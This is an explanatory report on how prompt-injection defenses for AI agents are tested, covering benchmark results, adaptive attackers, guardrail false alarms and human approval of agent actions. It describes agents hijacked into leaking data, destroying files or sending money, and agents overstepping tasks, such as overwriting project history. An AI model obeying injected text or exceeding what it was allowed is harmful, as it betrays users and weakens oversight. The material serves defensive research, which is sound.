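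The counts below are invented. Each run involves one page. Filter A discards any page that contains an instruction, while Filter B removes only the passages it classifies as malicious.

| Invented counts | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reached the goal (of 100 attack runs) | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent finished the user's task (of the same 100) | 55 | 4 | 62 |
| Filter flagged a harmless page (of 100 harmless runs) | – | 85 | 3 |
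| Agent finished the user's task (of the same 100) | 75 | 10 | 73 |

Filter A has the lowest attack success rate, at 1%, but it is impractical to use. A filter that discarded every page would have an even lower rate, because this measure doesn't account for the useful content a filter removes.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested how three small open models chose tools for running a computer network. Without a guardrail, the models took an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack cases. Spotlighting reduced this to 18.3%, and a fixed list that banned the tool for changing network settings reduced it to 5%. But the ban also blocked every change the network's managers had approved.

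A gate that looked up each change in the approval records allowed all the approved changes and none of the 240 attacks. This result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 1.6%, and it assumes that attackers can't alter the records. Each test covered only a single tool call. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model just before tool execution, also reports both task completion and attack success.

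### AgentDojo in 2024 and now

In 2024 the best model completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. More capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%, but its many false alarms made the agent much less useful. These figures are now mostly of historical interest.

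The benchmark's standard attack rarely works on some newer models. In the *AutoDojo* tests by Ma and colleagues, it succeeded in 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added guardrail. Any filter tested on that model with this attack will therefore get a near-perfect score, even if it blocks no attacks.

It's not clear how much of this improvement is general. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, think that many newer models were probably trained on widely used attack wordings, including this one. A model could then recognize the test but be worse at resisting attacks it hasn't seen.

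The score also depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user lets outside text decide. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when the user let the text determine the action, as with "do everything on my to-do list".

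### Harmless text that resembles a command

AgentDojo's web pages are mostly short plain text, while real web pages are full of hidden form fields, code comments and calls to action that a classifier can mistake for injections. Zhang and colleagues included this clutter in BrowseSafe's benchmark. It has 14,719 pages, with and without injections, modeled on pages that a commercial browser agent had read. They used 3,680 of them for testing.

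One benchmark scored more than 20 detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages let through. Guessing would score 50%. The detectors averaged 90.2% on pages with no harmless text that resembled an attack, but 81.2% on pages with three such passages. Adding more made little difference. The detectors averaged 84.9% on attacks that gave explicit instructions and 74.6% on attacks written to blend in with the page.

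The detectors failed in different ways. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, flagged almost no harmless pages but caught only 22% of attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a detector without extended reasoning, caught 87%, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 27% of harmless pages. BrowseSafe's own classifier caught 84% and took less than a second per page. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a 1% false alarm rate, but their scores imply a rate just under 2%.

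Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for an agent that reads many pages. If the errors were independent, an agent that read 50 harmless pages would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

BrowseSafe's classifier also had the advantage of training on pages from the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training it without examples of some of the ways an injection can be placed in a page. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.905 to 0.788 on those placements. It did as well as before on websites it hadn't seen.

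These figures are not attack success rates, because no agent acts on the pages. An injection that gets past the classifier can still fail if the agent ignores it.

### Tasks that change along the way

A filter can do well on AgentDojo by treating every outside instruction as hostile, because the benchmark has few helpful ones. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require this, and each includes at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow. For example, a shop may ask for a code that it has just emailed. AgentDyn's tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the benchmark includes 560 attack cases.

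These are the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

| Guardrail | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate (share of attack cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

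PIGuard and ProtectAI are real versions of Filter A. They stop nearly every attack, but the agent can hardly do anything. PromptGuard 2 does little harm until an attack appears, and then discards the whole tool result, including the parts the agent needs. Marking the text costs almost nothing and doesn't help much. (CaMeL, which plans everything in advance, completed no tasks at all.)

Li and colleagues used older models for their main comparison because the standard attack has little effect on newer ones. Without a guardrail, it succeeded in 0.9% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1. Attacks that they wrote specifically for AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded only slightly more often, at 3.0% and 5.6%. Adding PIGuard to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the share of tasks it completed when not under attack from 71.7% to 13.3%, far too large a loss for protection against an attack that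 almost never worked.

Li and colleagues consider trained resistance the most practical approach. Their example is Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to follow the user rather than outside data. It completed 55% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 9.0% of cases. The original Llama model completed only 10% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 11.9% of cases. It seems unlikely that training against injections alone would help a model complete more than five times as many shopping and file-management tasks, so the two setups probably differed in other ways too.

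All these figures come from tests in which Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to do so. In a real product, users might have stopped some of the successful attacks when asked to confirm.

### Legitimate actions that look like attacks

Pre-execution checks also raise false alarms. Several estimate how strongly outside text influenced a proposed action, assuming that too much influence indicates an attack. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, August 2026) showed that ordinary tool use looks much the same by this measure.

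Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user has authorized the same transfer whether they include her account number or the agent looks it up with a banking tool. Ahad and colleagues built 24 pairs of such cases and had two models score how much each action looked like an attack. With both models, the score was higher in all 24 pairs when the detail came from a tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing Alice with an unauthorized recipient did.

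No cutoff caught every unauthorized action without also raising false alarms. A cutoff strict enough to avoid all false alarms caught only 25% of the unauthorized actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

Two complete guardrails were also tested. AgentWatcher, which has a model reason about the text that influenced the agent, lowered attack success from 16% to 0% on 200 inputs, but task completion fell from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. It generates a reference call with outside text under tighter control, compares each proposed call with it, and allows exact matches. Unauthorized calls matched more often than authorized ones, so they reached AttriGuard's stricter review less often.

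AttriGuard still helped in complete runs, reducing unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9% on 14 more natural tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request. The agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized call, but in none of the nine where it blocked a legitimate one. These results show that the share of calls a guardrail blocks is a poor guide to how a run ends, but the numbers are small and the 24 pairs were constructed for the purpose, so they can't be used to estimate how often false alarms happen in practice.

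A guardrail can instead check, as ROPE does, whether each argument's source had the authority to supply it. In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a guardrail, AuthorityFlow, and tested it on 144 attacks that left the user's intended action alone and altered only a detail, such as the recipient. With a Qwen3.6-27B agent, attacks succeeded 93.1% of the time without a guardrail, 69.4% with spotlighting and 9.0% with AuthorityFlow. When there was no attack, AuthorityFlow lowered task completion from 90.3% to 82.6%. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks with AuthorityFlow, because blocking an altered action doesn't carry out the correct one. Adding a repair step raised this to 58.3%.

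### When the attacker adapts

Fixed tests are good for comparing defenses under equal conditions. AgentDyn, for example, can show that PIGuard reduces an agent's usefulness far more than spotlighting does when the model, tasks and attacks are the same. But Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defense against any specific attack is extremely easy to build, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

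In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues tested filters against an automated attacker that adapts. The attacker was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and had six rounds to improve each attack. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, attack success against PIGuard rose from 0.0% of cases in the fixed test to 28.0% with the adaptive attacker, and against ProtectAI from 7.2% to 15.4%. The fixed test had therefore ranked these two filters in the wrong order for anyone facing an adaptive attacker.

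## Tests in which the attacker may try repeatedly

The adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* had six rounds to improve each attack. Real attackers can keep trying indefinitely, and an attempt may require only sending an email. A guardrail that stops 99.9% of attempts can therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Developers now publish figures for repeated attempts in system cards, the reports on safety tests and safeguards released with new models, but these figures are easy to misread.

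### The arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a 2.0% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.02, so p ≈ 0.13%. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts would then be about 74%.

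But Anthropic's other figures show that the attempts aren't independent. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% of the time, but the reported figure is 2.0%. The gap is much wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against which a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time. Independent attempts would give about 38% within 15 tries, but the reported figure is 20.0%.

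The reason is that the benchmark averages over scenarios, and some are much easier to attack than others. If every attack succeeded in one of 50 scenarios and none succeeded in the other 49, the attacker's average chance of success would be 2% after one attempt and still 2% after a thousand. Anthropic's test of agents that control a computer through its screen comes close to this extreme. It has 14 scenarios with 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about nine scenarios.

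VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A single attempt against its computer-use agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would have been practically certain to succeed. The 78.6% rate would match attacks succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios.

If every scenario has its own fixed success rate, 74% is the most that 1,000 attempts could achieve, and the real figure is probably a good deal lower. But an attacker who learns from failures doesn't have a fixed rate. Gray Swan's benchmark can't measure this kind of learning because it uses attacks written in advance, about 40 per scenario.

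An attacker also doesn't have to keep trying the same victim. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker could send one email to a thousand inboxes. If the same model handled all the mail, the outcomes would be closely related, and probably either most of the agents would resist or most would comply. Few such emails might work, but one that did could affect many people at once.

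### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built its benchmark with two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and with several developers. The benchmark grew out of public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. The July version had 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. In each, the attacker wants the agent to do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. After removing duplicates, the builders kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic adopted the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on an older one for several releases.

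By September the version Anthropic used had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on almost the same set, with 1,810 attacks. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
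| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Opus 5's figure more than doubled in two months, to 4.8%. The new scenarios and attacks probably explain most of the increase, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse too. Anthropic also ran the tests with its misuse filters on this time, and these hand some requests to an older model. Redoing the earlier calculation with the new figure gives about a 96% chance of at least one successful attack in 1,000 independent attempts, up from 74%. Extrapolating from 15 attempts to 1,000 is not very reliable, and the result also depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes.

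The lowest attack success rates are based on very few successes. Anthropic reports five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, so five more would have doubled the rate.

The test conditions also differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is for a version with safeguards enabled. These differences shouldn't favor Claude, so the large gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to attribute to them.

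Models that were targets in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because contestants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets, which makes the comparison fairer. But every Claude figure in the September column then measures resistance to attacks written for some other model, whereas a real attacker would work on the model the victim uses.

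OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted injections in outside content in 96.23% of queries, and GPT-6 Astra resisted them in 99.79%. These are per-query averages, so they can't be compared with the 8.5%, which is a chance over 15 attempts. OpenAI trains its models against attacks from this kind of automated attacker, so the internal scores may partly reflect that training. The Gray Swan figure is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

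These results describe the previous generation of Claude, since Anthropic released the next version on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### An attacker that trains on the test

For coding agents, Anthropic uses a stronger attacker called Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then runs Shade against the new models on the same scenarios without further training, making 200 attempts at each scenario.

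Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It runs each test with and without "probes", which scan tool results for injections.

| Model and test | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
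| Opus 5, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, September, stronger Shade | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, September, stronger Shade | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

In July, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in about one in 180 attempts and about one in three scenarios. Both rates come from the same 8,000 attempts. The rate per attempt is useful for comparing models, but the rate per scenario is more relevant to someone who expects a determined attacker.

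The September card also introduced a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, up from 2.68% for the earlier version on the same 40 scenarios. Probes blocked most of the attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts, far less often than against Opus 5 without probes, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

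Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't think the rates reflect real attacks. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they face, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices them. This objection is fair for a company's private system but weaker for a product that anyone can buy, because an attacker can subscribe to the same coding agent and practice on it without the eventual victim noticing. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues made the general point that defenses that hold against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker adapts.

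The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% between July and September has a different explanation. From September, Anthropic required outside testers to leave its misuse filters on. When the filter for cyberattacks triggers, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers in place of the one the user chose, and Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. It answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. With the older Shade, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but none did among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger Shade, none succeeded among 2,826. (The filter doesn't select requests at random, so these zeros may flatter Fable 5.1 somewhat.)

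A guardrail against misuse had thus weakened the protection against hijacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A test of the new model alone, rather than the whole system that users get, would have missed the problem.

Gray Swan also found that its earlier runs of the Claude 5 models labeled "without thinking" had in fact let the models reason before acting. The corrected figures suggest that reasoning helps Opus 5 resist injections in computer use, where 3.57% of attempts succeeded without it and 0.18% with it. All figures in the table above are for models with reasoning on.

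### Browser agents and a score of zero

Anthropic published results for Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, in November 2025. An automated attacker that combined methods known to work had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded without added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's first release, and 1.4% with improved ones. Three other models showed the same pattern. For Haiku 4.5, for example, the original safeguards lowered the rate only from 12.0% to 11.1%, while the improved ones lowered it to 2.4%.

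Most of the protection in the released extension therefore came from better classifiers and from how the software responded to their alarms. The company wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

The July system card reports results from a new browser test with 129 scenarios, attacks from professional red-teamers, and 10 attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. The 31.5% isn't comparable to Opus 4.5's 8.0%, because the attacks and environments were different.

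Anthropic then turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. One attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the Opus 5 result correctly and noted that it held only with auto mode on, but 129 scenarios are too few to support the article's title.

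If the attacker can break a share r of all scenarios like these within 10 attempts, the chance of seeing no breaks in 129 scenarios is (1 − r)^129. This falls to 5% when r is about 2.3%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but this assumes that the 10 attempts at each scenario are independent, and the computer-use results show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

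Even the 2.3% applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In September, Anthropic repeated the test with 110 scenarios, and again no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Red-teamers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7. These results are good evidence that attacks which worked on an older model now fail. They don't show how auto mode would do against people trying to beat it, and in the coding test a better attacker made a very large difference.

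### Live bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses in a live system. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly. In July the company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5, so that model's card did not include bounty results.

Automated attackers are a poor substitute for human ones. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform them at finding creative attacks. People can also adapt their attacks to what a model does, which a fixed collection of attacks can't do.

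Bounties are less useful for measuring risk. Participants choose what to attack and when to give up, so a low success rate could mean that the model is robust or that people spent their time on hopeless ideas. Bounties mainly help the developer find weaknesses and then repair them, usually by training the model on the attacks that worked.

### Many attacks of the same kind

How much such training helps depends on which attacks are in the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared collections from two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each tool attacked small open models on AgentDyn's 560 attack cases. The researchers kept all the injections that worked, trained the models to resist them, and tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack not used in training. In two of the three, the attacker could revise each attack about 250 times.

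PISmith was the more successful attack tool, but training on its injections protected the agent less well in the worst case. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning on PISmith's collection, the most successful of the three unseen attacks hijacked the agent in 19 of the 40 cases, whereas the worst result after training on RL-Hammer's collection was 11 of 40.

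The same thing happened in three of the four comparisons, which covered two models and two training methods. The evidence is thinner than this sounds:

| Model and training method | Worst result, PISmith data | Worst result, RL-Hammer data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
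| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Only the first difference is large. The two collections for Llama-8B were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of quantity. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) accurately reports that a larger set of attacks produced agents that were easier to hijack, but the sets came from different tools. The study didn't compare larger and smaller sets from the same tool, so it doesn't show that adding examples does harm.

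After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-4B agent trained on RL-Hammer's data completed 54.64% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.82% for the one trained on PISmith's. It may also resist attacks better partly because it carries out fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

He and colleagues think the main cause is repetition. An attack tool rewarded for each success tends to settle on a few strategies and reword them. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, which can change while the strategy stays the same. A model trained on thousands of successful attacks may therefore learn to resist only a few strategies.

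To test this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection and reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for a separate set of attacks. If a tool keeps finding new strategies, its score should keep rising as its collection of successful injections grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine intervals. The measure depends on a language model's judgment at several steps, but the results support the researchers' explanation.

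The paper's own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that the list doesn't yet cover. Failed injections don't earn this bonus, so the attacker can't collect it by writing nonsense. The score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE then trains the agent to consider whether each action serves the user's request, and gives feedback on individual words of its output instead of a single pass or fail for the whole task. This is meant to stop the agent from learning to quit whenever something looks suspicious. Ordinary training had caused that problem in Llama-8B, whose completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 40.21% to as low as 15.46%.

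After PIPETTE's training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of harmless tasks, up slightly from 61.86% before. Attackers who could revise their attempts succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 test cases across the three models tested this way. According to Zorz, the researchers chose those cases because simple attacks had already worked in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't represent everyday use.

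## Studies of people approving an agent's actions

Most of these tests don't include a user who can reject the agent's action. In many products, the agent asks the user for approval before it acts, and the user's answer is the last check. That check works only if the agent asks when it should and the user notices when something is wrong.

### How an agent asks

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, the July 2025 successor to Operator, to ask before finalizing anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also describes a "watch mode" for sensitive sites, such as a bank or mailbox where the user is logged in. On these sites, the agent pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

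Even when watch mode keeps users at the screen, it can't make them pay attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people overseeing browser agents, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen. They often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

Coding agents can ask for approval much more often. When Anthropic published *Beyond permission prompts* in October 2025, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before changing files or running most commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), many such prompts show only the raw command, which is little help to someone who doesn't program. It may not help a programmer much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code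 is in that file.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts. It lets the agent run commands freely within certain folders and approved servers, so the agent asks only to go outside them. Anthropic found that this cut prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Another way is to have a model answer the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the procedure:

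1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking, and then reasons at more length about anything it flagged.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

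The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier may be unable to determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

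Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and by mid-November interactive Claude Code sessions started in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

### Whether the agent asks when it should

OpenAI measures how often its models ask for confirmation when they should. The table compares ChatGPT agent with a model from a year later, whose results are in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

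| Cases where the model should ask | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100.0% | 98% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 99% |
| Actions in general | 91.0% | 93% |

The two tests may not have used the same cases, so the small differences don't mean much. OpenAI also considers the 91.0% too low, because many of the recorded failures weren't real failures. Still, the general score for models from GPT-5.2 onward in the later card stayed between 91% and 94%. These models almost always ask before spending money, but fairly often don't ask before lesser actions. The scores don't count unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would get 100%.

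Developers can now write their own rules about when GPT-5.6 should ask for confirmation. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI tested such rules in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files. With a written confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorized outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, since it seldom overstepped even without the policy.

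### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval.

As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and that people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%, so some had probably switched from approving each step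 to stepping in when something looked wrong.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), interprets the change as growing trust, but adds that part of it may come from users changing a default they never liked. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed about risk from the start.

Reading everything takes effort that people hoped the agent would save them. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent's reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it.

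A hypothetical example shows the risk of approving requests without reading them carefully. An agent asks for approval 100 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the user reads one prompt in ten with care. The agent therefore makes a harmful request about every ten days, or 36.5 times a year. If careful reading always catches a harmful request and a quick click never does, the user approves about 33 of these a year. The user catches one only about every 100 days, after some 10,000 prompts, and so rarely sees a benefit from reading carefully.

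This user approves 99.99% of all requests, while one who read every prompt perfectly would approve 99.9%, so you can't tell a careless user from a careful one by the approval rate. Anthropic's 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people click without reading, since most of the requests were probably fine. The 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people pay attention to some questions, although many may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they noticed a danger.

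Usage data shows what very large numbers of people do, including how many turn the checks off, but not whether the actions they approved were harmful. Anthropic tried to find out by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The flagged sessions also leave out any harm that the safety systems missed.

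*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports involving agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. These counts show that both problems occur in practice, but not how often an approved action does damage, because people write incident reports when something has gone wrong.

### Whether people notice a bad action

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

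Adding a person to auto mode would hardly have improved the result. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, could explain the drop. But the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

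Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Someone with a real production database would probably check more carefully, but even four times the testers' rate would be only 54%. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, but these seem to be rare. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls.

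People who don't work in software did better in an independent experiment, though on a different kind of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

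| Who decides what to ask about | Average prompts | Overreaching requests that users approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the assistant asks about every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model passes some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user's own rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% |

The second row shows no sign that fewer prompts make people more careful. The model sent the user all seven overreaching actions and only three legitimate ones, but people still approved nearly half of the seven. The difference between 40% and 46% may well be due to chance.

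Users who wrote their own rules set 114 of 140 to "ask", deferring most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they received. Part of the gap may arise because participants who had chosen "never" for private data saw no requests for it, which left less cautious people to answer them. Yan also recruited some of this group separately instead of assigning them at random.

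Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some users may have wanted the lounge pass. The study shows that people often let an agent go beyond its task when the extra action looks useful, which is a different failure from missing a command that destroys data.

People can also miss errors when they check finished work instead of single actions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them.

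### Fewer prompts, or a model that answers them

The case for fewer, better-chosen confirmations is that people have limited attention and most prompts waste it. A sandbox can remove the prompts that don't need a decision, and the remaining ones can describe consequences ("this deletes the shared copy") instead of commands. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people can engage with a question when they understand what it is about. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough.

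Having a model approve actions avoids the fatigue, but how well it works depends heavily on the test. Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands in the tester study, and Anthropic reported in March that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

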